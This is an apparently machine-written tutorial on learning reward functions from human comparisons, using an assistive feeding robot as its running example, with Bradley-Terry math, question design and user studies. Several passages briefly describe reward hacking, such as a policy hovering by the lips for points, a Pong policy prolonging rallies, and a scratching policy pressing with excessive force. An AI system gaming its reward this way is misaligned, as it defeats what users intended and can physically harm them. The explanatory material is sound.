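# Learning Reward Functions from Human Preferences and Checking Them Against What Users Intended

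## What a reward learned from preferences is meant to capture

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot what a person wants by asking that person to choose between examples of its behaviour. The person repeatedly watches two or more recordings and picks the one they like better. A program then searches for a reward function, a rule that gives each moment of behaviour a number, so that the recordings the person picked get higher totals. The robot trains on that rule, usually in simulation, until it behaves in whatever way earns a large total. The method suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write down what makes it good. However, the rule may match nearly every pick and still reward behaviour that the person never wanted, and this failure is easy to miss.

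A robot arm that feeds a person who cannot use their arms picks up a bite, carries it to the mouth and waits. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues report in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* that 1.8 million Americans needed help with eating in 2010. One of their co-authors, a man with quadriplegia, told them that eating "is so individualized, with so many intricacies". Two robot arms can both deliver the food, but one may come in too fast for this user or arrive in the middle of a sentence.

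### The feeding arm in the terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, guided by a reward. A state is the situation at one instant, and an action is what the robot does next. In the simulated feeding task from *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019), the robot reads the angles of its seven joints, the force on its hand, and the position and orientation of both its hand and the person's head. Its action is a change to each joint angle. A policy is the rule that picks the action. A trajectory is the ordered record of every state and action when the policy runs for one bite, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory.

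A reward function $r$ gives a number to each state $s$ and action $a$. The return of a trajectory $\tau$ is the sum of those numbers from the first step to the last:

$$R(\tau) = r(s_0,a_0) + r(s_1,a_1) + \dots + r(s_T,a_T)$$

Some versions discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor that shrinks with time. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

A learning algorithm maximises the total reward, so rewards that each look sensible can add up to favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose an engineer gives the arm 1 point for every step with the spoon near the mouth, and 5 points for delivering the food, which ends the bite. An arm that hovers by the lips for a hundred steps earns 100 points, while one that feeds the person promptly earns only a handful. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards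 and found that they tended to judge how good each state and action was in isolation.

### Why engineers struggle to write the reward

Erickson and colleagues hand-wrote a reward function for a robot that feeds a person, and it shows how much an engineer has to decide. One part rewards the robot for moving the spoon towards the mouth and getting food in. The other subtracts penalties for treating the person badly, each with its own weight: 0.25 for the speed of the robot's hand, 0.05 for forces above 10 newtons near the mouth, 1.0 for spilled food and 1.0 for food that enters the mouth too fast. The weights determine how much each penalty counts against the others. For a single arm, the speed term counts the hand's speed twice, so the robot loses 0.1 points per step when its hand moves at 0.2 metres per second. Over ten such steps, it loses as many points as it would for one unit of spilling.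 Someone who hates slow meals would want different weights from someone who hates stained shirts, and neither could easily say which weights they wanted.

In practice, engineers design rewards by trial and error, training a policy on a guess, watching how it behaves and then revising the reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight groups of authors who described how they had designed a driving reward had worked this way. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to set the eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander so that the reward would match an expert's preferences. Five of them saw only the returns that their weights gave to pairs of recorded landings. They changed the weights 50 times on average, and the policies trained on their final rewards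 touched down on the pad in 20% of runs. The standard error was also 20 percentage points, which with five people implies that about one reward worked and the other four produced almost no successful landings. The other six also saw a score for how well their reward's ordering of the landings agreed with the expert's. They changed the weights 44 times on average, and their policies touched down on the pad in 63% of runs. The groups were small, but the task was laborious for both.

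Rewards that look reasonable can also go badly wrong. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) cites a simulated robot that was supposed to slide a block across a table but slid the table instead, and a simulated car that was rewarded for speed and spun in circles.

Language models now do much of this guessing and often write better-scoring rewards than people do, but those rewards can still miss what users intended. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a model proposes a reward and revises it based on how the trained policy performed. One resulting policy for scratching an itch earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The paper attributes such failures to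 task descriptions that usually state what to achieve but leave out most of how to achieve it, even though how the spoon moves is most of what matters to a person being fed.

### Why ask for comparisons

The user could instead show the robot what to do, but demonstrations can be hard to give and may not reflect what the user wants. Someone who cannot use their arms can hardly guide a robot's arm by hand. Remote control is awkward for anyone because, as Palan and colleagues point out, many interfaces control fewer joints than the robot has. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) cite evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do, so even a perfect demonstration of their own driving would teach the car to drive too boldly.

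A second option is for the user to score each bite from 1 to 10, but they would have to keep the meaning of a 7 steady over a long session. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also tested both kinds of data with a program in place of the person, to remove human inconsistency. Comparisons still worked much better on simulated robots, where the size of rewards varies a lot, but neither kind was reliably better on Atari video games.

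To compare two options, a user only has to recognize which one they prefer. They don't need to control the robot, rate the options on a scale or explain their preferences. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) had a robot arm move an object to a place that only the user knew. The robot located the place by asking the user which of two next moves they preferred.

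But each answer carries little information. A choice between two trajectories yields at most one bit, so ten answers can separate at most 1,024 candidate rewards, and a badly chosen question yields less. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that asks whether it should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The question splits the range of speeds in half, but no passenger could answer it.

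Comparisons are not easy for everybody. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, showed ten adults with paralysis videos of a robot helping to prepare a meal. Covering every pair of settings would have taken 153 comparisons. The participants got through about 41 before a 30-minute limit, or one every 44 seconds, with severe fatigue. Saying or typing what they thought of the robot took them about six minutes. Christiano and colleagues' paid contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, on clips of one to two seconds. The tasks differ too much for a direct contrast, and asking about every pair is the most laborious design. Still, the evidence that comparing is easy comes largely from people without the impairments that a feeding robot is meant to help with.

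### What the user chose, what the program fitted, what the user wants

Three things are easy to run together here.

The choices form a finite list, and each entry records two trajectories and the user's answer about which is better. The learned reward is a function fitted to this list, but it returns a number for any state and action, including ones that none of the trajectories contained. The intended reward, which nobody can observe directly in a real person, is the function that would rank behaviours as the user wants in every situation.

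A user's choices can differ from what they intend because they make a mistake or because the clip doesn't show something that matters. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty on large motor forces from their simulated robot tasks because a person watching a video cannot see those forces and so cannot reflect them in their answers. A video doesn't show the contact force on a patient's skin either, although the patient would feel it.

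The learned reward can depart from intent even when every answer is right, since many reward functions fit the same answers. Say the user picks the slow approach over the fast one in twenty pairs, and in all twenty the slow approach also keeps the spoon level. A reward for slowness and a reward for a level spoon both explain the answers perfectly. The two rewards disagree when a bite needs a tilted spoon, and the twenty answers don't help to choose between them. This happens in practice. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated feeding robot on a reward that predicted new choices very well but favoured moving the spoon behind the person's head.

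New situations come up often during meals. Nanavati and colleagues worked with a user to list what can interrupt a robot-fed meal: the user coughs, gets pulled into a conversation or takes half a bite, food falls off the fork, or the robot stops too far from the face. A learned reward will rank the robot's options in each of these cases, whether or not any comparison covered them. The researchers left much of this to the user, who can pause the robot, redirect it or take back control at any moment. For rare events, that is probably better than hoping the reward generalizes correctly.

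*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar point about rewards that engineers write by hand. A designer writes a reward with certain scenarios in mind, so the reward is evidence about what the designer wants and should be interpreted in light of those scenarios. A user's choices should be interpreted the same way, as good evidence about the bites the user saw and weaker evidence about other bites.

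### Three ways to get at intent

In simulation, researchers can write down a true reward and have a synthetic user (a program that consults the true reward) answer the comparisons. They then fit a learned reward without looking at the true one, train a policy on it, and score that policy on the true reward. This check is exact and easy to repeat. Christiano and colleagues used it to show that training with 700 human answers per task came close to ordinary training on the true reward across eight simulated robot tasks. But the true reward is written by hand and has the problems described above, so success shows that the method can recover a stated objective, not that the objective is a good one. On one task, a four-legged walker, human answers beat synthetic ones, apparently because people were told to favour an upright robot and this guided training better than the written reward's bonus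 for staying upright.

With a real user, the nearest substitute is to hold back some comparisons, or ask for more, and measure the share that the learned reward predicts correctly, called its held-out accuracy. Such predictions can track personal taste. In *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025), 60 people used a website to go through five meals with an assisted-feeding robot. As the meals went on, the system's guesses moved closer to the choices people reported about which dip they wanted, how they would signal for a bite and whether the robot should talk. That system personalises a planner instead of fitting a reward to comparisons, but the check is the same. The check is limited because the test comparisons tend to resemble the training ones. If no clip in either set shows a tilted spoon, even perfect accuracy doesn't show whether the reward scores a tilted spoon as the user would.

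The remaining way is to train the policy, run it, and ask the user about the robot's behaviour. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. The developers of *WAFFLE* (2025), a system that uses wearable sensors to time a feeding robot's bites, saw that people opened their mouths in anticipation as the spoon came close, which made the robot stop short. They changed the robot to finish the movement once it was within five centimetres of the mouth. But people can disagree about the behaviour they see. When two raters scored videos for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, their ratings of whether the robot had done the task correlated at 0.83, but their ratings of whether it had done so naturally correlated at only 0.54. Both raters were also co-authors of the paper. For feeding, the person being fed is a better judge than anyone watching a video, and is also the person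 a bad policy can hurt.

### Origins, and the order of the work

Learning from rankings of behaviour goes back at least to 2011 and 2012, when Riad Akrour, Aaron Wilson and their co-authors worked on small problems with hand-designed features. Two papers from 2017 set the pattern for later work.

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) addresses the difficulty of demonstrating or scoring the motion of a robot arm or a car. The researchers had the system generate its own questions, each designed to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible, and tested it on simulated driving and then with real people. They also noted that the learned reward depends strongly on which environments and trajectories the training included.

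Christiano and colleagues used a neural network as the reward function and asked people hundreds or thousands of quick questions about short segments of behaviour. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, from 900 answers collected in under an hour.

For the feeding arm, the work runs as follows.

1. Record trajectories that differ in ways the user may care about, and ask the user to compare them.
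2. Fit a reward function to the answers, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of a choice depend on the difference between two returns.
3. Allow for the ways in which real people choose differently from that model.
4. Pick the next comparison for what its answer will settle.
5. Train a policy on the learned reward and watch it feed a simulated person.
6. Where a true reward exists, measure how far the learned reward is from it.
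7. Go back to the user with new choices and with the behaviour itself.
8. Trace any fault to its source, correct it and train again.

Collecting comparisons, learning the reward and training the policy generally form a loop. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the true one, because the policy soon reached situations that were not in the early clips. On the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

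## Asking users to compare robot behaviour

A comparison question consists of the behaviour the user sees and the answers they can give. After two bites, one screen might only let the user press left or right. Another might let them call the bites equal, mark how much better one was, or say what they disliked. Richer answers can give the program more information, but most also take more effort from a user who may be tired, hungry, or have trouble using a mouse.

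### How much an answer can carry

Bits measure how much an answer narrows things down. Suppose the program expects the user to pick the left-hand bite with probability $p$. On average, the answer then carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 when both answers are equally likely, and falls to 0.47 when the program is already 90% sure. That is the source of the one-bit limit on a two-way choice, which holds however long or detailed the clips are.

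Part of that bit may be noise. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, subtract the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the user's reward function were known. If the two clips are identical, the user can only guess. The guess is unpredictable but reveals nothing about the reward function, so the information gained is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If half of the candidate rewards clearly favour the left bite and the other half clearly favour the right, the user answers with confidence and the information gained is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

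With $n$ possible answers, the ceiling is $\log_2 n$ bits.

| Question | Possible answers | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two? | 2 | 1 |
| Which of two, or about equal? | 3 | 1.6 |
| What should change? (three features, each up or down) | 6 | 2.6 |
| How much better? (slider with 21 positions) | 21 | 4.4 |
| Rank four | 24 | 4.6 |
| Which of two, on each of five qualities? | 32 | 5 |

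A user can rank four bites in 24 ways, and each ranking shows which bite the user prefers in all six pairs. Six separate left-or-right answers could come out in 64 ways, but 40 of those are contradictory, such as putting A above B, B above C and C above A. A ranking of four therefore carries at most 4.6 bits of information, not six. Real answers carry less because people make mistakes and the program can often predict what they will say.

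### Two clips, and what to do when they look the same

In the simplest kind of comparison, the user watches two clips and presses a key for the better one. Scoring each clip separately can also be light work. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated trajectories one at a time and put their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. But they used the ratings differently. Participants used between 4 and 12 rating classes, and some put only one trajectory in a class. Comparisons avoid this problem because two people with different scales can still agree on which clip is better.

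The difficulty of a comparison depends on the pair. Participants in *CRED* (2026) had the same task for pairs from three different selection methods, which was to pick the robot trajectory they preferred. Their median scores on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, ranged from 1.83 for the easiest method to 2.67 for the hardest.

Some hard pairs are worth asking about anyway. A user who wants the spoon to stop 5 centimetres from their lips can easily choose between 5 and 20, but the program can't infer from that answer whether they would rather have 5 or 8. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) describes this trade-off. Close decisions are probably harder for people, but a program needs them to learn exactly what someone wants.

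An "about equal" button lets users answer close questions honestly. Bıyık and colleagues modelled it using the smallest difference that a person can perceive. Under their settings, a synthetic user facing two trajectories with identical returns presses "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each side 27% of the time. The button consistently reduced wrong answers in their simulations. It may also have helped because a tie is evidence that the two returns are close. In their experiments with real people, however, they forced a choice, so they did not test whether people use the button as the model assumes.

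### Ranking several at once

To rank four bites, a user watches four clips and puts them in order. This compares six pairs of bites, and asking about each pair separately would take twelve clips. But the user has to keep all four clips in mind, and misplacing one can put several pairs in the wrong order. For example, putting the best bite last gets three of the six pairs wrong.

Rankings can also reveal that a user's preferences change with the situation, which pairwise comparisons can miss. Suppose a user wants fast bites when hungry and slow ones when talking. When hungry, they rank the bites fast, medium, slow, and when talking, they reverse the order. If the two situations are equally common, each option in a pair wins half the time, just as it would if the user didn't care about speed. Full rankings distinguish the two cases, because a user with these preferences only ever gives two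 of the six possible orders.

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) used rankings to separate two sets of preferences that were mixed in this way. The theory it relies on guarantees that this is possible for two sets if each question contains at least six trajectories, so participants ranked six at a time. Twenty-four people ranked simulated moon landings, and 26 people, working in pairs, ranked clips of a robot putting a banana on one of three shelves. Each person or pair answered 40 questions, which comes to 240 clips. The paper warns that longer rankings might take too much time.

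Rankings can also be combined with other ways of teaching. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey let a person guide a robot arm through a whole task, push it to correct part of a motion, or rank its attempts. Only ranking can be done without touching the robot.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets the user compare whole groups of behaviours. The interface arranges all the recorded behaviours in a tree, with similar motions together. The user selects two groups and says which is closer to what they want. In an evaluation with experts, this produced 86.7% more preferences than pairwise comparison. The gain in information is probably smaller, because one judgement about two groups can count as many pairwise preferences.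 The user also has to work a dense chart with a mouse, which many people who need a feeding arm cannot do.

### A slider for strength of preference

Pressing "left" doesn't show whether the user slightly prefers the left bite or strongly dislikes the right one. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) replaces the buttons with a slider that runs from a strong preference for one trajectory to a strong preference for the other. In the paper's model, the slider's position is proportional to the difference between the two returns, until the difference is so large that the user pushes the slider to the end. Suppose the user likes slow bites and a level spoon, and the left bite is slower but tilts the spoon more. Choosing the left bite shows that the slower speed matters more to the user than the extra tilt. A slider halfway to the left also indicates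 by how much.

The slider had 21 positions, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, but people's answers are less precise than that. After pilot trials, the researchers set the standard deviation of the random error in these answers at 0.35, or three and a half steps, so neighbouring positions meant almost the same thing.

They tested the slider against three buttons (left, right and about equal) on a robot that serves drinks, with 18 people in one study and 14 in another. Each person answered ten questions per method. The rewards learned from the slider predicted ten further answers clearly better, but those answers also came from a slider, which may have favoured them. When people watched the best trajectory under each reward, their ratings did not differ significantly. Participants also found the buttons slightly but consistently easier, and did not find the slider more expressive. For a user with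 limited hand control, dragging a slider to the right spot takes a lot of effort for a benefit they may not notice.

### Saying what should change

With comparative language, the user watches one clip and says how the next one should differ, for example "slower" or "further from my face". In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) infer from each remark that the user would prefer a version with that change to the one they saw. They also infer that the user would probably prefer that change to any other they could have asked for, since it was the one the user mentioned.

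The program has to learn what the words mean for the robot's motion before anyone uses it. For a robot that picks up a spoon hanging above a stove, the researchers recorded 321 trajectories and paired them with 496 sentences, which they had used a language model to expand from short lists. The sentences covered only three features (the arm's speed, its distance from a pan, and how well it picked up the spoon), so despite their varied wording they expressed about six different meanings. The method is also designed for explicit comparisons, and the researchers leave remarks such as "Be careful around that stove" to future work.

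Ten people first used remarks to improve a single trajectory, for up to ten rounds. They liked the experience, but some needed many more rounds than others. The researchers suggest one reason is that the robot could only choose among 32 recorded trajectories, which may not have included what everyone wanted.

The same ten people then taught the robot a reward twice, once with 20 remarks and once with 20 comparisons. They scored language 23.9% higher on average in a survey, and their ratings of the robot's best trajectory showed that it learned faster from language. Nine of the ten called language time-efficient, and only one said that of comparisons. However, eight called comparisons convenient, while six said that of language. A remark took 11.3% less time than a comparison, a small saving given that the user watches one clip instead of two. Typing probably took up much of the time saved,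 and speaking might be faster for people who can speak clearly.

### Separate answers for separate qualities

Sometimes a user can't choose between two clips because each is better in a different way. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that puts toast on a plate. In one run it uses its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Users of the system judge which run was better on each of several qualities, such as speed, hygiene or smoothness, and can name the qualities themselves.

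In the toast task, annotators compared 295 pairs of runs and gave 1,477 answers under 41 labels, or about five answers per pair. Each answer came about 1.85 times faster than a single overall preference, because the annotators watched the videos once and then answered several questions. At that speed, giving five answers about a pair would still take about 2.7 times as long as giving one overall preference.

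On four tasks with a real robot arm, policies trained on these answers succeeded 75% of the time on average, against 33% for policies trained on one overall preference per pair. Collecting many more overall preferences, to roughly match the number of answers, raised success only to 34%, so the number of answers alone does not explain the difference. Policies that imitated successful runs, without using preferences, reached 37%. Each figure for a single task is rough because it rests on 20 runs, but the gap is large. The gap was much smaller in a simulated task of putting two objects away, where separate answers gave 84% success and the same number of overall preferences gave 79%, a difference within the margin of error.

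Annotators wrote their own labels for only one of the four real tasks, the toast. The researchers chose the qualities in advance for the other three, so the results are better evidence for asking about qualities separately than for letting users name them.

If a user says separately that one bite was faster and the other was neater, the program still doesn't know which quality matters more to them. Torne and colleagues train a policy that takes a target score for each quality, so someone can request more speed or more care when the robot runs, but somebody still has to pick the targets. For a feeding arm, it makes sense to ask which bite the user prefers as well as which was faster and which was neater.

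### What it cost ten adults with paralysis

Few studies of this kind involve the people the robots are meant for. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies in which real people gave feedback to train a robot. Ten were pilots with fewer than 25 participants, and the larger ones did not recruit a representative sample of the intended users.

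The study by Shankar and colleagues is a useful exception. Its ten participants had partial or complete paralysis and an average age of 45. They scored 48.1 out of 91 for physical independence and 33.9 out of 35 for communication and thinking, so they had severe physical limitations but little trouble understanding the questions. They watched videos of a wheeled robot with an arm fetching things in a kitchen. The researchers wanted to know how fast each person wanted the robot to move, how often to notify them and how close to come.

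Each participant answered in three ways, in varying order. In one, a questionnaire, they picked a level for each setting in seven parts of the task. In another, free feedback, they watched the task in phases and said or typed what they thought, in 4 to 226 words. The questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and the free feedback took 6 minutes 16 seconds.

The third was the pairwise task that participants had to abandon after 30 minutes, when they had done about 41 of the 153 comparisons. At that pace, the whole set would have taken nearly two hours.

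Free feedback scored better than pairwise comparison on every part of the workload questionnaire. Compared with the questionnaire about settings, free feedback was less demanding mentally and physically, and participants felt they had done better at it, but their average effort and frustration were slightly higher. The researchers attribute this to one of the ten participants, who was exhausted after going straight from the pairwise task to free feedback. Without that person, average effort and frustration were lower for free feedback than for the settings questionnaire.

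A language model then turned each person's comments into rules, such as keeping a medium distance by default and a greater one when approaching the user's side. It sorted the comments with a framework from occupational therapy to work out the physical or psychological need behind each one, then wrote a decision tree of yes-or-no questions for each setting.

Two experts found all 42 inferred preferences in the trees. Participants reviewed the policies made from their own comments, and most agreed that the settings suited them and that they would use the robot. Three occupational therapists judged that the policies matched what people had said and avoided physical and practical risks. They also pointed out that the robot would not adapt by itself, for example by sending fewer notifications as the user grew comfortable. The paper reports 86.7% agreement for the participants and 90.0% for the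 therapists, but these figures measure how often raters came within one point of each other on a five-point scale, not how many approved.

Shankar and colleagues asked about every pair because they wanted to allow for circular preferences. A program that chooses its questions well would not ask about every pair. Their example is a user who prefers fast to slow and silent to talkative, but is startled by a robot that is both fast and silent. These preferences aren't really circular, and a reward function can handle them with an extra term for the combination of fast and silent.

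The study also measured effort but not accuracy. The pairwise answers were too incomplete to show which method best captured people's preferences. The output was a set of decision trees rather than a reward function, and the researchers have not yet run them on a robot. The researchers cite evidence that people react to videos of simple tasks much as they do to a real robot, but the study left out feeding, which they say still needs testing.

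Asking users directly was the quickest and simplest method, and it is probably best when a preference corresponds to a named setting, such as speed or stopping distance. Comparisons are more useful for things the user recognises but can't easily describe, such as whether a robot's approach feels natural.

### Setting up the clips

There is less evidence on how to cut and film the clips, and most of it comes from what researchers chose to do rather than from tests of alternatives.

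Users can judge short clips quickly, and each answer applies to only a few moments of behaviour. But Torne and colleagues show full runs, because two short segments may come from different stages of a task, which makes them hard to compare. A bite is usually short enough to show whole. If it isn't, both clips should start and end at the same events, so that the user doesn't have to compare scooping in one clip with delivery in the other.

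Shankar and colleagues filmed their robot from the participant's position and from overhead. For feeding, the participant's view shows how it feels to have a spoon approach, and a side view would show how far from the mouth the spoon stops. The user still needs the real robot to judge force and temperature. Wilde and colleagues added a button that restarts both videos together, which makes differences in speed easier to see.

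Both clips should begin in the same state, with the same head position and the same food on the spoon. Otherwise the user may pick the clip with the nicer food, and the reward function will be fitted as if they had chosen it for the motion. But the starting state should change from one question to the next, or the answers will only cover one situation.

"Neither" can mean that the bites are equally good, that the user can't see a difference, or that both are bad. It is better to record these separately because they call for different responses. A tie is evidence that two returns are close, although Torne and colleagues discard ties. If the user can't see a difference, the camera angle may be the problem. Bıyık and colleagues asked about this separately after every question. If both bites are bad, a forced choice records the less bad one as preferred, and the data don't show that the user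 would have refused both. This matters most early in training, when much of what the robot does is bad.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes an interface that discourages ties and shows the true return above each clip to help when the choice is close. In the kind of comparison the paper illustrates, most labellers still preferred the clip with the lower return, because a high-scoring segment can look clumsy. The displayed return, which would not be available with a real user, may still influence labellers who are unsure. Their answers will then agree with the true reward partly because they could see it.

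Who initiates feedback also matters. In a virtual reality experiment by Coroiu and colleagues, a robot moved around people, some of whom gave feedback when the system asked for it and others whenever they wanted to. Volunteered feedback was a better guide to how safe people felt. Users can answer comparison questions only when the program asks them, so a feeding arm should also let users object in the middle of a bite and record the time of each objection.

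## Fitting a reward function to the answers

To turn a list of answers into a reward function, a program needs a formula for the probability that a user with a given reward function would give each answer. It then searches for the reward function that makes the recorded answers most likely.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most programs use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Their model gives each trajectory a strength of $e^{R}$, where $R$ is its return, and assumes that the user picks each trajectory in proportion to its strength. Writing $A \succ B$ for "the user prefers A to B",

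$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}$$

The exponential keeps the strengths positive even when returns are negative. Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{R(A)}$ gives

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}=\sigma\big(R(A)-R(B)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two returns matters. If two bites have equal returns, the user picks each half the time. A bite that leads by 1 point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 points wins 95% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

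Now suppose the user has answered $N$ questions. Call the bite they preferred in question $i$ $A_i$ and the other one $B_i$. If the answers don't influence each other, the probability of the whole list is the product of the separate probabilities. The program takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and flips the sign so that a better fit gives a smaller number:

$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \sigma\big(R(A_i)-R(B_i)\big)$$

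Training minimises the cross-entropy loss. An answer adds 0.01 to the loss if the model gave it a 99% chance, 0.69 if the model gave it 50%, and 4.6 if the model gave it 1%. For a tie, Christiano and colleagues add half the loss for each possible answer, and this sum is smallest when the two returns are equal. They leave out pairs that the person could not compare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that minimising this loss is logistic regression, a standard statistical method, with differences in reward as the input.

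### One update by hand

Say the return of a bite is a weighted sum of two features, how slowly the spoon moves ($x_1$) and how much it tilts ($x_2$):

$$R(\tau)=w_1x_1(\tau)+w_2x_2(\tau)$$

The weights start at (0, 0), so every bite has a return of 0 and every answer has a 50% chance. The user then prefers a bite that scores 1 unit higher on slowness and 0.5 units lower on tilt than the alternative, so the feature difference is $d=(1,-0.5)$.

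The program changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For a single answer, the loss is $-\log\sigma(w\cdot d)$, and differentiating it gives the update

$$w \leftarrow w+\eta\,(1-p)\,d$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the user's actual answer and $\eta$ is the step size. With a step size of 1,

$$w=(0,0)+1\times(1-0.5)\times(1,-0.5)=(0.5,-0.25)$$

The preferred bite now leads by $0.5\times1+(-0.25)\times(-0.5)=0.625$ points, and the model gives the user's answer a probability of $\sigma(0.625)=0.65$. Repeating the update twice with the same answer raises the probability to 0.74 and then 0.80. The steps get smaller because the factor $1-p$ shrinks as the prediction improves.

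Weights of (1, 0.75) would give the preferred bite the same 0.625-point lead while rewarding tilt instead of penalising it. The program can separate these two rewards only with a comparison in which slowness and tilt differ in a proportion other than 2 to 1. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines connectivity as a measure of how well a set of comparisons separates possible rewards. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, connectivity depends on how much the feature differences vary in the direction in which they vary least. If every pair differs in the same 2-to-1 proportion, connectivity is zero and more answers of the same kind don't help.

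If a set of weights predicts every answer correctly, doubling the weights always lowers the loss, so they can grow without limit. When each trajectory has its own score, the score of a trajectory that wins every comparison can grow in the same way. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the classical condition for preventing this is that a chain of wins leads from every trajectory to every other. Small sets of answers often don't meet this condition, so programs penalise large weights, cap their size or stop training early.

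### Extending the model to rankings

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The user picks the best bite, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each stage, the chance of picking a bite is its strength divided by the total strength of the bites still available. For three bites with returns of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of ranking them in that order is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0}\times\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0}=0.665\times0.731\approx0.49$$

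The reverse order has a 2% chance. With only two bites, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry, and the loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability, so a program can fit pairs and rankings together. Treating the ranking as three separate pairwise answers gives it a probability of 0.47 instead, and leaves a 13% probability for circular answers, which a ranking can't contain.

### Three kinds of reward model

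These formulas work for any function that produces returns. More flexible functions can represent more preferences, but they generally need more answers.

| Reward model | What someone must supply | Typical number of answers | What it cannot represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A list of features | Tens to low hundreds | Anything outside the features, or a preference for a middle value of one |
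| Gaussian process | A short list of features and a measure of similarity | Tens to low hundreds | Anything outside the features |
| Neural network | Raw states or images | Hundreds to thousands | Anything that its input does not show |

In their work on combining demonstrations with comparisons, Bıyık and colleagues use a weighted sum and keep a probability for every possible set of weights, rather than choosing one set. After each answer, they multiply each probability by the chance that a user with those weights would have given that answer, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

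Three candidate sets of weights for the feeding arm are (1, 0), for a user who cares only about slowness, (0, −1), for one who cares only about a level spoon, and (0, 1), for one who likes a tilted spoon. Each starts with a probability of 33%. The answer in the worked example has a 73%, 62% and 38% chance under these candidates, so their probabilities become 42%, 36% and 22%. One answer has barely separated slowness from a level spoon, and keeping only the most probable set of weights would hide this. Real weights can take infinitely many values, so Myers and colleagues draw a sample of them with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which moves at random between sets of weights and visits the more probable ones more often.

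A weighted sum can only favour more or less of each feature. If a feature is the distance from the lips at which the spoon stops, the best distance is always the shortest or the longest possible, never a value in between such as 5 centimetres. An engineer can solve this by adding the square of the distance as another feature, since $10x-x^2$ is highest at $x=5$, where $x$ is the distance in centimetres. But they have to realise that the user might want a middle value.

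A Gaussian process handles middle values without such additions. It treats the reward as an unknown function of the features and assumes that bites with similar features have similar rewards. A formula called the kernel sets how quickly this similarity fades as the features diverge. The fitted model estimates the reward of any bite with a margin of uncertainty, which is widest for bites whose features differ most from those of the bites the user compared.

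Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, fitted a Gaussian process to comparisons. They modeled the answers with the cumulative normal curve, which closely resembles the logistic curve. Fitting a Gaussian process to two-way answers has no exact solution, so they used the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable reward values and centers a normal distribution on them.

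In one study, ten people taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf with eight targets, using shot speed and angle as the only features. Each person also answered five random test questions. After 15 training questions, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of the test answers and a weighted sum predicted 62%. Those are about 37 and 31 correct answers out of 50, so the gap in accuracy is uncertain. The difference was clearer when people rated the best shot under each reward, with 6.9 out of 9 for the Gaussian process and 3.4 for the weighted sum.

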